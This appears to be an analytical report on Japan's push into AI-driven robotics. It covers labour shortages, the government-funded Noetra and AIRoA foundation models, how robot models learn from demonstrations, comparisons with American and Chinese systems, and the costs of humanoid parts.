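Reorganising work could, on paper, do the most to reduce the shortage. If six in ten of the surplus clerks METI projects moved to frontline jobs, the frontline shortage would disappear without any additional robots. Few people expect office workers to take up manual trades in other cities, but retraining and better pay could start now. Hoshino assumes that physical AI will reach only 5% of its potential by 2030, so robots will play a minor part in easing the shortage for the rest of this decade.

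### What happened when Japan adopted robots

The longest study of industrial robots in Japan found that they were associated with more jobs. In *Robots and Employment* (2024), Daiji Adachi, Daisuke Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito followed robot purchases from 1978 to 2017. They used changes in robot prices to separate the effect of robots from that of industry growth, because growing industries buy more robots and hire more people anyway. Welding robots, for example, became cheaper relative to assembly robots, which gave carmakers a stronger reason to automate than makers of electrical goods had. Where falling prices led companies to buy more robots, employment also rose. Across local labour markets, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by about 2.2%.

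The likely reason is that robots cut costs, so companies sold more and needed more people for the work robots didn't do. Many were exporters and could grow by selling to a world market. A nursing home can't expand in the same way because it has a fixed number of beds.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). They used differences between prefectures in care-robot subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. In a later study that followed homes over time, they again found more staff and better retention, along with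 less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores.

This is reassuring for workers but a problem for the government's argument, because a robot that leads a care home to hire more people has not reduced the need for labour. It may have made the job bearable enough for people to stay, which helps an employer who can't find staff but is different from replacing missing workers.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI robots. The first study covered traditional factory robots, and the care robots were mostly narrow aids, such as sensors that monitor residents in bed and devices that help lift them. A multi-purpose robot that could do most of a job might well replace people, in which case neither study would be a good guide. If AI robots stay slow and need supervision, as many do today, employers will probably see results closer to those in the studies.

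### What employers and unions want

The national organisations of employers and workers have mostly argued about working hours and pay, and they were far apart at the growth council's meeting on 22 April 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes. Yoshinobu Tsutsui, chairman of the big-business federation Keidanren, asked the government to let more employees work under the discretionary system, which pays them for an agreed number of hours regardless of how many they work. Ken Kobayashi of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry wanted looser rules for varying hours over the year and better conditions for small companies to raise wages.

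Tomoko Yoshino, head of the trade union confederation Rengo, rejected both changes to the hours rules. She argued that in a society short of labour, employers need to make work safe enough for all kinds of people to do it, and the state should tighten the limits on overtime step by step. She also wanted the growth strategy to commit to sharing the gains with the public. None of the three mentioned robots in their remarks. Takaichi sided partly with business and told the labour minister to review who may work under the discretionary system, with safeguards against abuse.

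Two members from the AI field discussed robots. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, suggested that robots could do some of the housework and that Japan could export its high standard of service in the form of robots. Miku Hirano warned that physical AI will take years to produce results and asked for short- and medium-term goals to keep public support. Hirano also expected inequality to grow between people who can move to more valuable work and those who cannot.

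Care workers had no representative of their own in the discussions, although care is one of the government's main arguments for robots. Rengo represents employees in general. Care workers' experience will matter a great deal because they decide on each shift whether a machine is worth using.

### From a need to a market

A shortage of workers creates a need for robots, but robot makers can only sell to employers who can afford them. Many employers who can't find staff can't pay much, and low wages also make a robot a worse investment.

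If the invented hospital robot from the previous section, which cost 10 million yen with software, installation and maintenance, lasts five years, it has to save 2 million yen of labour a year to pay for itself. In METI's first estimate, an hour of work in essential services such as care, shops and transport cost 2,702 yen in 2021, so the robot would have to replace 740 hours a year, or about two hours a day. METI expects the hourly wage to reach 4,918 yen by 2040 if its growth policy succeeds, and the robot would then have to replace little more than one hour a day. If the economy stagnates and the wage reaches only 3,582 yen, it would have to replace an hour and a half. Higher pay is therefore both an alternative to robots and one of the conditions for selling them. Where the state fixes the price of the service, as in care, the state would have to raise fees or subsidise the machines.

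Even buyers who can afford robots need not choose Japanese ones. A hospital that is badly short of staff will buy the cheapest robot that works, and if a foreign company wins the order, it may also get the operating data.

METI points out that populations are also shrinking in much of Europe, in China and elsewhere in East Asia. This gives Japanese makers potential customers abroad, but it also gives Chinese makers a reason to develop the same machines for a much larger home market. Japan has aged first, but that is a head start of a few years at most, and only if Japanese employers start buying robots in large numbers before Chinese employers do.

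## Building the AI models that control the robots

The Japanese government is funding two AI models for robots. Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) are building a large general model that should understand text, images, sound and eventually physical space. AIRoA is building an open model specifically for robots. Noetra gets nearly all the money, but AIRoA should be first to deliver a model that moves a robot, around June 2027. Both projects rely on data from Japanese workplaces, much of which is unsuitable for training robots.

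### How a robot learns to move boxes

An imaginary warehouse near Osaka receives cartons of many sizes, some crushed or badly taped. Workers lift the cartons from pallets onto a conveyor belt. A playback robot can't do this because the next box is never quite where the last one was, so the company wants to use a two-armed robot on wheels.

People first show a robot what to do. An operator controls its arms remotely to lift one box after another, often by moving a second pair of robot arms or holding virtual-reality controllers. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the position of every joint, the force on the wrists and the operator's movement commands. It saves the recording with an instruction such as "put the boxes on the belt". Developers call one attempt from start to finish an episode.

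A VLA then learns from thousands of episodes. It usually starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text what boxes and belts look like. Developers add a part that produces movements and train the model to imitate the operators. In the simplest version, a computer adjusts the model to minimise

average of ‖a − f(o, i)‖²

where o is what the robot observes, i is the instruction, a is the operator's movement and f(o, i) is the movement the model predicts. This simple error has a flaw. If half the operators pass to the left of a post and half to the right, the average of their movements leads straight into the post. Many newer models therefore learn to generate one plausible movement instead of the average. They also predict a short sequence of movements at a time, which an ordinary controller turns into motor commands.

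Robots trained by imitation perform poorly once something goes wrong. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. If the robot grips a box off-centre, the next camera image is unlike those it was trained on, so its next movement is worse and the errors build up. Long tasks are the most likely to fail. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task only about 60% of the time.

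Developers train robot models in simulation when practice with real machines would be slow or expensive. They build a virtual warehouse, vary the weight, friction and lighting, and reward the model for successful lifts. Nvidia reported in March 2025 that it had generated 780,000 synthetic movement sequences in 11 hours, equal to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real recordings improved the performance of its robot model, GR00T N1, by 40%.

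Simulators are less reliable at predicting how damp cardboard bends or when a gripper slips on tape. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists this gap between simulation and reality as a possible barrier, and the ministries plan mock-up workplaces where developers can test and adjust their models. Developers can also train a world model on video to predict how scenes change. The model can then predict the result of each of several grips, so that the robot can choose the best one. It can also generate new training examples, though the physics in a convincing video may still be wrong.

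The resulting robot foundation model can handle many boxes but hasn't been trained on data from this warehouse. A system integrator records perhaps 200 more episodes on site and continues training the model on them. The model also has to run on the robot's own computer, which has little computing power to spare, so developers can train a smaller model to copy the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation.

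In its second week, the robot lifts a carton with a wet base by the sides, and the bottom opens. The force on its wrists drops suddenly and it stops. A remote operator takes over and lifts the next wet carton from below. The system saves data from the seconds before the accident and from the operator's correction, and an engineer labels the first as a failure and the second as the right response. The developers also simulate wet cartons of different weights. They train a new version of the model on both new and old data so that it can still lift dry boxes, then test it on unfamiliar cartons and install it on one robot before the others.

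The government hopes to start this cycle across the country. The cycle breaks down if nobody labels the failure, or if the warehouse operator won't allow the video to be sent off-site.

### Noetra's general model

SoftBank and other companies founded Noetra to develop Japanese AI models. Its core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The investors include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, along with steelmakers, banks and AI startups. Noetra's head, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run it and calls the project a last chance for Japan (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026). According to Asia Times, Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI and other developers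 of advanced general-purpose models.

The state has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) over five years, including 387.3 billion yen (2.4 billion dollars) for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. Later payments depend on progress (Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*). Almost 40% of the maximum is therefore allocated to the first year, when Noetra will have produced the fewest results.

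The project, officially named FRONTia, has two parts. Noetra develops and releases the models, while AIST leads longer-term research with institutes in Japan and abroad. Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, according to GENIAC (2026), the website of a METI and NEDO support programme for AI developers. Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from the core members, AIST and Preferred Networks, an AI startup that also builds robot control technology. At AIST, Yukiyasu Domae's group is working on a VLA for robots that cooperate with people, and on ways to use data from one type of robot to train another.

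Noetra will first use computers run by Japanese providers. Its own data centre is to have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and a capacity of 140 megawatts, enough to train models with around a trillion parameters, according to Verdict. IDC (2026), a market research company, puts the data centre's theoretical performance at no less than 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's supercomputer for AI.

| Date | Noetra and AIST | AIRoA |
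|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Start of work on a reasoning model, mainly for language | |
| April 2027 | Construction of the data centre begins | |
| Around June 2027 | | Open beta of the robot foundation model |
| June 2028 | The data centre opens | |
| March 2029 | Model for text, images, video and sound | |
| March 2030 | | NEDO contract ends |
| March 2031 | Model that can also reason about physical space | |

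The schedule leaves nine months between the opening of the data centre and the March 2029 target. If construction ran six months late, Noetra would have to do most of the training on rented computers. The model with the most obvious value for robots, which can reason about physical space, is not due until 2031. That is nine years before the target date for the 30% share, and robot makers will have to choose their software long before then.

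NEDO can stop the project. Under NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, outside experts will test the released model every year, compare it with progress elsewhere and decide whether the work should continue. NEDO hasn't yet chosen the tests, but it expects to use established benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including reasoning about images and sound, and to revise the targets every year.

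Revising the targets every year makes sense because AI changes so quickly that a target set in 2026 could be trivial by 2029. But it also lets NEDO lower them if Noetra falls behind. None of the tests NEDO has mentioned so far requires a robot to do anything, so Noetra could pass them all with a model that is little use for physical tasks such as moving boxes.

### AIRoA's open robot model

AIRoA's project is more directly linked to robots than Noetra's. Its NEDO contract runs from fiscal 2025 to 2029 and covers both the general model and models for particular jobs. AIRoA aims to receive 20.5 billion yen (about 127 million dollars) from NEDO by 2029, according to one of its job advertisements, while Noetra could receive almost 50 times as much.

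Much of the difference comes from computing, because a large general model needs thousands of chips. But there are usually too few good recordings from real machines to train robot models, and buying more chips doesn't produce more recordings.

AIRoA published its first large dataset in 2025 (*AIRoA MoMa Dataset*). It contains 25,469 episodes, or about 94 hours, all from Toyota's Human Support Robot, a one-armed machine on wheels. The recordings include the force on the robot's wrist, which many datasets lack, and labels that divide each task into smaller actions.

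AIRoA also plans to put robots in at least 35 homes, according to NEDO's summary of the project. Operators will steer the robots remotely at first, and a VLA will gradually take over. AIRoA plans to turn every use and every resident's comment into training data, and it can serve more homes as the robots need less help. The plan is for companies to build their own services on the system later. Thirty-five homes won't produce much data by international standards, but the project will show fairly soon whether use in homes improves the robots enough for AIRoA to expand. The main sign of progress will be a month-to-month fall in how often a person has to step in per hour of use.

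The summary lists VLAs among AIRoA's existing assets but gives no success rates for them. The beta should therefore be judged on robots and in rooms that AIRoA did not use for training.

### How the two models are meant to join

The ministries want developers to use Noetra's model to train robot models, for example by distilling it or by using synthetic data it generates. The model is supposed to generate such data by March 2029 for companies that build their own models. A robot developer could also start from Noetra's model and add the part that produces movements, as in the box example.

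AIRoA's beta is due a year before Noetra's data centre opens and almost two years before Noetra's model for images and video is due, so AIRoA has to build the beta on something else. The strategy promises a robot model based on Noetra's work "as early as possible" but gives no date. A version that uses the full abilities of Noetra's model looks realistic in 2029.

Their rules for access also differ. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* plans to release Noetra's trained weights, the numbers that make up a model, within Japan. AIRoA intends to publish its model as open source, so anyone could use it, including robot makers in Shenzhen or California. If AIRoA distils Noetra's model and publishes the result, Japan's competitors will get some of what Japan paid for. This may be a fair exchange, because an open model attracts more users and outside improvements. But it conflicts with the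 aim of keeping the benefits in Japan, and the published plans don't resolve that conflict.

AIRoA could test whether Noetra's base model is worth using for robots by training one robot model on it and another on the best foreign open base model. Both would use the same recordings and be compared on the same tasks. If the Japanese base made no difference, supporters of the larger project would have to justify it by security or by uses other than robots.

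### Support for other developers

GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) has helped Japanese AI developers pay for computing power since February 2024. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of robot policies, it now also helps pay for robots that collect data and for "data factories", where developers record and process demonstrations in bulk. METI offers separate prizes for useful applications.

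In May 2026, METI and NEDO chose nine projects to make industrial data usable for AI and two to develop robot foundation models, according to *METI and NEDO back AI-Ready data and robotics models under GENIAC* (2026). One of the robot model awards went to Turing, a self-driving car company that GENIAC had supported three times before (Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026)). Its model is for autonomous driving. Some of the technology may carry over to robots, but sales of self-driving cars don't count towards the 30% target.

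The data projects are also only loosely connected to robots. None of the nine project titles in NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／製造業データ等の AI-Ready 化に関する研究開発（GENIAC）」実施予定先一覧* mentions robots. SyntheticGestalt is working on data about chemical compounds. Stockmark is developing an AI agent that interviews workers to record their unwritten knowledge in a usable form, and FastLabel wants to turn production workers' skills into structured data. FastLabel's project could help a robot learn a manual job if it captures movements as well as descriptions. Overall, the programme will probably do more for factory software than for multi-purpose robots.

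### How far ahead the American and Chinese models are

Developers choose their own robots, tasks and scoring, so success rates from different papers can't be ranked against each other. The results below were published between 2023 and late 2025. Companies in both countries have kept working since, and the gap may now be larger.

Physical Intelligence, an American startup, trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data from seven types of robot and 68 tasks (Black and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). AIRoA's first dataset is less than 1% of that size. In early 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0's weights, which Japanese developers can download and adapt.

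In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence addressed the weakness of imitation described above by letting robots practise real tasks, having people correct their mistakes, and training the model on both the attempts and the corrections. The tasks included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Japan wants to set up the same cycle, which this work shows can already run on real robots.

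In China, AgiBot used about 100 robots to record more than a million episodes of training data. Its open GO-1 model succeeded in over 60% of attempts at complex tasks, according to *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025). It did much better than an earlier Chinese model in the same tests, but it still failed too often for use in a warehouse.

| Project | Country | Robot data for training | Published result |
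|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | United States | About 10,000 hours | Handles many tasks on several types of robot |
| π*0.6 (2025) | United States | Earlier data plus the robot's own practice | About half as many failures on some hard tasks |
| GO-1 (2025) | China | More than 1 million episodes | Over 60% success on complex tasks |
| AIRoA's first dataset (2025) | Japan | 25,469 episodes, about 94 hours | A dataset, not a test of a finished model |
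| Noetra | Japan | Not published | First model still in development |

Even good test results are weak evidence that a robot is ready for work. Many tests consist of a few dozen attempts. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In the hypothetical warehouse, where the robot moves 400 boxes an hour, a 99% success rate would mean four failures an hour, and 99.9% would mean one every two and a half hours. The developers would need about 3,000 consecutive lifts without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that the robot fails less than once in a thousand lifts.

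Independent testing is still new. In *RoboArena* (Atreya et al., 2025), testers at seven universities chose their own tasks and compared pairs of models on the same type of robot, without knowing which model was which. They made more than 600 comparisons of seven models. Blind tests like this are harder to game than a developer's own demonstration. Entering AIRoA's beta in one would show how it compares with foreign models, but not how reliable it is over a full shift.

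Japan is behind in published robot data and results, and some of its experts accept that it trails in AI more widely. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the FRONTia launch in July that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models (GENIAC, 2026). He thinks Japan has a better chance in robots because of its strength in manufacturing.

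### Is Japan's factory data an advantage?

At the same event, Takaichi and Akazawa repeated the government's argument that workplace data could make Japan competitive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Japan's industrial know-how a national asset that the country should not outsource. Nvidia is selling Japan the chips for the project, so his endorsement is weak evidence.

Old robot logs are the weakest part of the argument. A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns from images, instructions and movements recorded together, but traditional factory robots mostly log joint positions, motor currents and alarms, and many have no camera. The logs are also so repetitive that a welding robot following the same path a million times produces little more than one example's worth of training data. Engineers can use such logs to predict wear, tune controllers and make simulators more realistic,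 but not to teach a robot to pick up an unfamiliar box.

Data from other types of robot can help train a model. The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023) pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. In tests on robots with small datasets, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) is a model for robots that tidy up homes. In the first phase of its training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than these robots, such as fixed arms and web data, yet the robots could work in homes that were not in the training data. Both results support Japan's plan to combine data across companies, but only for recordings that link a robot's camera images to its actions.

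Companies have to clean and label workplace data, clear the rights to it and anonymise the people in it. Small timing errors can also ruin a recording. If a camera's clock is 0.2 seconds behind the arm's and the arm moves at one metre a second, the image shows the hand 20 centimetres from its logged position. A model trained on such recordings would learn to put the hand in the wrong place. According to slides published by MAFF, the agriculture ministry, some company documents make no sense without expertise, such as knowing how to read a technical drawing.

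The strategy does not estimate how much existing data is usable. The share usable for training VLAs directly is probably small, and new recordings will matter more for this than archives.

Recording demonstrations isn't especially expensive. At METI's figure of 2,702 yen an hour for work in essential services, 10,000 hours would cost about 27 million yen (170,000 dollars) in wages. Robots, space, spoiled recordings and labelling could raise the total to 20 times that, still under 3% of what AIRoA hopes to receive from NEDO. Japan can therefore catch up on data if it organises the work well. But any competitor with money can do the same, so a large archive offers little protection.

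Japan is better placed to collect data on touch and force. Web video shows a hand tightening a screw but not how much force it applies. METI plans to build datasets on friction and touch with companies in the GENIAC programme, and Japanese factories have skilled workers and precise sensors from which to record data. Dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could also provide data that no other country has, but this would mainly help robots that work in dangerous places, because a ruined reactor has little in common with a hospital corridor or a warehouse.

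#### Will companies share it?

Companies have good reasons to keep their best data to themselves. A video of an assembly line can reveal how a manufacturer achieves its quality, and recordings from a care home show residents in private situations. A company that contributes data also pays for cleaning and labelling it, while its competitors get the same improved model. Fanuc and Yaskawa have invested in Noetra, but they compete for the same customers, and buying shares doesn't commit either to hand over data.

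The government plans "data spaces", systems in which each company keeps its own data and decides who may use it and for what. METI has also introduced companies that will provide training data for FRONTia. According to GENIAC, officials in the programme were still exploring how to share data safely and divide the benefits.

Dividing the benefits fairly is difficult because it is hard to tell how much one company's data improved the model. The most direct method is to train the model with and without that data and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to repeat for hundreds of companies. Paying companies per usable hour of recordings would be cruder but easier to run, though it would reward easy, repetitive work unless recordings of unusual cases earned more.

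Sharing recordings is most likely to work for jobs that give no company a competitive edge, such as carrying boxes, opening doors and cleaning floors. Companies could build a good basic model by pooling recordings of these jobs, while keeping the details of their own production private. But the ministries' claim that other countries can't copy Japan's tacit knowledge is mainly about specialised skills, which companies have the most reason to withhold.

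### A Japanese model or a foreign open one

The government's main worry is that Japanese companies will have to give their workplace data to foreign AI companies. It also worries about payments to foreign software companies and whether those companies will keep supplying their models. NEDO thinks robots that learn from valuable industrial data need a domestic model that Japan can use without fear in the future.

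How much data leaves Japan depends more on where a model runs than on who trained it.

| Option | Where the workplace data goes | What still depends on foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model through a cloud service | To the provider's servers, possibly abroad | Access, price and updates |
| Foreign open model on computers in Japan | It can stay with the user | New versions and their licences |
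| Japanese model on computers in Japan | It can stay with the user | Chips and some other technology |

A warehouse that downloads π0 and adapts it on its own computers doesn't have to send any video to California. The fear of data leaving Japan is therefore a strong argument against relying on foreign cloud services, but not against using foreign open models. The ministries propose closed networks, access controls and rules for storing and moving data. Without these protections, a Japanese model could leak data too. People can also extract some training data from a published model, so AIRoA will have to consider this risk before it releases a model trained on recordings from people's homes.

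The case for a domestic model is stronger on long-term control. The developer of an open model can stop publishing new versions or change the licence for them. Companies that have already downloaded a model can keep using it, but they could fall behind within a year or two. Building large models also gives Japanese engineers experience they wouldn't get by adapting someone else's, and Japan would need engineers with that experience if every foreign developer closed its models.

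NEDO also argues that depending on foreign models would leave decisions about energy use to other countries, a concern for Japan because it imports most of its energy. This argument is less convincing, since Japanese developers can distil a foreign open model into a smaller, more efficient one.

A domestic model still leaves Japan dependent on foreign hardware. Noetra's data centre will run on Nvidia chips and networking equipment, and IDC heads its analysis of the project "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". NEDO mentions foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of general AI models, and similar controls could apply to chips. Dependence on foreign chips is less serious than dependence on foreign models, because chips that Noetra had already installed would keep working after an export ban. Noetra would, however, have trouble replacing them or adding more.

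The main arguments against building a Japanese model are cost and delay. Foreign open models are available now, and Japanese robot makers who wait for Noetra's model for images and video would lose more than two years of experience with customers. Japan also does not need its own model to meet the market target if the government counts robots by the nationality of the company that sells them.

It makes sense for most Japanese robot makers to adapt foreign open models now, keep the data in Japan and make the base model easy to replace. The recordings and tests they build up would remain useful with any model. Noetra would then need a better product to win these companies over. NEDO says it may measure the project's results by how widely companies use the model and what they report about it. If Japanese robot makers still prefer foreign models in 2029, when they can download Noetra's and compare,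 the state will have paid mainly for a domestic fallback and for training engineers.

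## Making robots and parts at a competitive price

Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so Japan's share was below 3%. Japan is far stronger in parts, especially the gears in robot joints. But parts in foreign robots will probably not count towards the 30% share, so Japanese companies also have to sell complete robots at prices close to those of Chinese makers.

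### What the parts cost

A humanoid's most expensive parts are its actuators, the units that move its joints. A typical actuator combines an electric motor, a reducer, a sensor that measures the joint's angle and a circuit board that controls the current.

The reducer converts the motor's speed into turning force. In a strain wave reducer, common in elbows and wrists, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside. The plug presses the cup's teeth into those of a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth. The joint therefore turns once for every 100 turns of the motor, with 100 times the turning force apart from friction losses. The teeth must fit together with almost no play, and few companies can make them precisely enough in large numbers.

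McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) gives the most complete cost breakdown. The parts for one humanoid cost roughly 4.8 to 24 million yen (30,000 to 150,000 dollars), and the industry's usual long-term goal is less than 3.2 million yen (20,000 dollars). The table takes its cost shares from McKinsey and its example suppliers from both McKinsey and *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3.

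| Part | Share of parts cost | Leading suppliers | Japan's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Part of the actuators, which make up 40–60% | Nidec (Japan), Unitree (China), Maxon (Switzerland), Kollmorgen (US) | Strong, but dependent on Chinese magnets |
| Reducers and screws | Part of the same 40–60% | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China), Schaeffler (Germany), SKF (Sweden) | Leads in precision reducers, but Chinese makers are catching up |
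| Sensors | 10–20% | ATI (US) and OnRobot (Denmark) for force; Nissha and XELA (Japan) and GelSight (US) for touch | Strong in several types; no company dominates touch sensing |
| Chips and control | 10–15% | Nvidia, Qualcomm and Texas Instruments (US), Infineon (Germany) | Weak in AI processors, stronger in sensors and older kinds of chip |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | One of several large producers |
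| Frame | 5–10% | No dominant supplier | Experienced materials and car-parts makers |
| Hands | Mostly counted under actuators and sensors | No standard design | No clear lead |

Bezold and colleagues priced robot parts for a European buyer ordering small numbers and found that hands were the largest single cost. The most sophisticated hands, with about 24 independent movements, easily cost more than 11 million yen (70,000 dollars) each. Cheaper hands usually wear out too soon for factory work. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025), joint actuators account for more than 30% of the parts cost of an advanced humanoid with five-fingered hands, but over 50% for some basic models without such hands.

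Many jobs don't need a human-like hand. METI's April 2026 slides show that engineers still choose or build a gripper for each task, and the ministry expects robots to do delicate finger work only after about 2030. A Japanese company could therefore start with a wheeled robot and simple grippers, which would avoid the cost of legs and human-like hands.

### How strong Japan's parts makers are

Japan is strongest in reducers. According to the trade guide humanoid.guide (2026), Nabtesco has 65% of the market for RV reducers, a sturdy type for heavily loaded joints, and Harmonic Drive Systems has 50% of the market for strain wave reducers. Chinese companies already have 42% of the strain wave market and a cost advantage of 30–70%. In China, Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share since 2018 and may have overtaken Harmonic Drive Systems, according to the newsletter thebodyproblem.

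Japan is also a large producer of other actuator parts, though usually behind China. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts Japan's share of world capacity at 30% for position sensors (China has 40%), 25% for precision bearings (China has 40%) and 20% for the boards that drive motors (China has 30%). This capacity includes parts for other industries, so the shares don't show how many Japanese parts go into humanoids.

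The cost of using a part depends on how long the robot works as well as on the part's price. Suppose a robot contains 10 million yen of parts, half of it actuators, and Chinese actuators cost half as much. Using them cuts the parts bill to 7.5 million yen. If the more expensive robot works for 20,000 hours and the cheaper one for 10,000, the parts cost 500 yen per hour of work in the first and 750 yen in the second. Japanese actuators could therefore be cheaper to use even at twice the price.

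They would have to prove that their parts last longer in a walking robot, though. A reducer built for a factory arm bolted to the floor isn't designed for the shocks of thousands of steps. Fraunhofer IPA found heavy wear, overheating and wasted energy when it tested the actuators of typical two-legged robots. Bezold and colleagues also warn that the cheapest actuators are good enough only for demonstrations, while top-quality ones can cost ten times as much. Durability may also be worth less while the technology is changing quickly, because a customer who expects to replace a robot after three years won't pay for joints that last ten.

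McKinsey points out that Japan's suppliers can already provide nearly every part of a humanoid, but it expects simple gearboxes and motors to become interchangeable goods with low margins. It recommends "smart joints", which are sealed units with a motor, gears, sensors and a small computer that detects wear before the joint fails. A robot maker could install such a unit without designing its own actuator, and the supplier would earn more than it does from a gearbox alone.

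### From one maker's design to standard modules

Robot makers in Japan have traditionally designed hardware and software together for each use. This works well for a car factory that orders hundreds of similar machines, but it is too expensive for shops, small workshops and care homes that each want a few robots for different jobs.

The government wants the industry to move in stages towards modules with standard connections. One company might make the wheeled base, another the arm and another the sensors, while a software company writes the program for stacking shelves. A robot company could then design and sell the product without owning a factory, by paying a contract manufacturer to build it. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat also wants common data formats and common ways of demonstrating safety, so that developers don't have to start again for every combination of modules.

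If ten types of robot each need a separate program for each of 20 tasks, developers have to write 200 programs. In the ideal case, where every robot understands the same commands, ten robot interfaces and 20 task programs are enough. METI's January 2026 slides propose an open development environment of this kind, with a testing platform to identify reliable software. Customers could also replace a module from a supplier that had raised its price or lost access to the market.

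AI makes it harder to build robots from modules. A model trained on one arm may perform badly on a longer one, because the same command moves the hand to a different place. At the March 2026 meeting of METI's expert panel, one member said the strategy has to address this dependence on the robot's body. A panel member from Yaskawa expected robot makers to take a base model and tune it for their own machines, so for now somebody still has to make the modules work together.

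That work suits Japanese companies, which McKinsey credits with a tradition of *suriawase*, adjusting parts to one another until the whole machine runs well. But better standards reduce the adjustment a robot needs. Integrating a multi-purpose robot into a factory now takes weeks to months, and McKinsey thinks AI could eventually cut this to days or even hours. It advises Japanese companies not to assume that integration alone will remain a viable business. If the government's modular plan succeeds, it will also help foreign companies assemble good robots.

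The change to standard modules will probably be slow enough for Japan to adapt. Humanoid makers still design many actuators themselves because no supplier sells what they need, and they can't yet promise suppliers enough orders to justify a new production line. McKinsey expects frames, batteries and computers to become standard modules first, and high-performance actuators and force sensors later. Japan's skill in fine adjustment should therefore keep its value longest in the parts that Japanese companies already make well.

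Parts suppliers outside Japan are already making deals with robot makers. One large automotive and industrial supplier agreed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months, with German, British and Chinese robot makers. Bosch is supplying parts to the German company Neura, and Canada's Magna has bought a stake in the robot developer Sanctuary AI. None of the parts makers McKinsey names in these deals is Japanese. The Japanese government hopes to turn its companies' technology into international standards, but robot makers will tend to design their robots around modules they can buy cheaply and in quantity, which China is currently best placed to supply.

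### Designing chips backwards from the robot

The government also wants chip designers to begin with the robot's task, an approach it calls "System to Silicon". Designers work out how quickly the robot must react, how much data it has to process and how much electricity it can use, and then choose or design the processor, memory and control chips to match.

If a glass slips in a robot's hand, it falls almost 5 centimetres if the hand takes a tenth of a second to react, but only half a millimetre if the hand takes a hundredth of a second. A large AI model may be too slow for this, so a small chip near the fingers should detect the slip and tighten the grip by itself, while the main computer can decide where to put the glass.

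Most humanoid makers combine Nvidia's Jetson computers with control chips meant for cars and factory machines. McKinsey finds that nobody yet sells a standard, safety-certified control unit for humanoids. This is an opening for Japan, which has experience with sensors, industrial control and reliable older types of chip. The strategy promises expert help with chip design and centres where companies can develop test chips with low-cost access to expensive design software and licensed circuits.

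Japan's weakness in chips is design. Its share of the world chip market has fallen from about 50% to less than 10%, and its Cabinet Office calls the shortage of chip designers an urgent problem. Low sales volume is another obstacle. A chip that cost 10 billion yen to develop would add 1 million yen to the price of each robot if 10,000 were sold, but only 10,000 yen if a million were sold. The whole world buys only tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so a chip made just for them is hard to justify. A chip that also works in cars, drones and factory machines makes more sense, and the government's plan covers all of these.

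### Who is selling robots in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026 differ widely. The market research company IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites lower estimates of 22,000 from Counterpoint Research and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. It also cites more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, even though the alliance counted only Chinese makers.

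IDC attributes about 78% of shipments to China, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 97%. The figures probably differ because IDC counted robots delivered to customers in China, while the higher figure covers Chinese makers' sales everywhere. If so, Chinese companies already export about a fifth of the world's humanoids. On the three lower shipment counts, a 3% share for all other makers would be only about 570 to 750 robots in six months.

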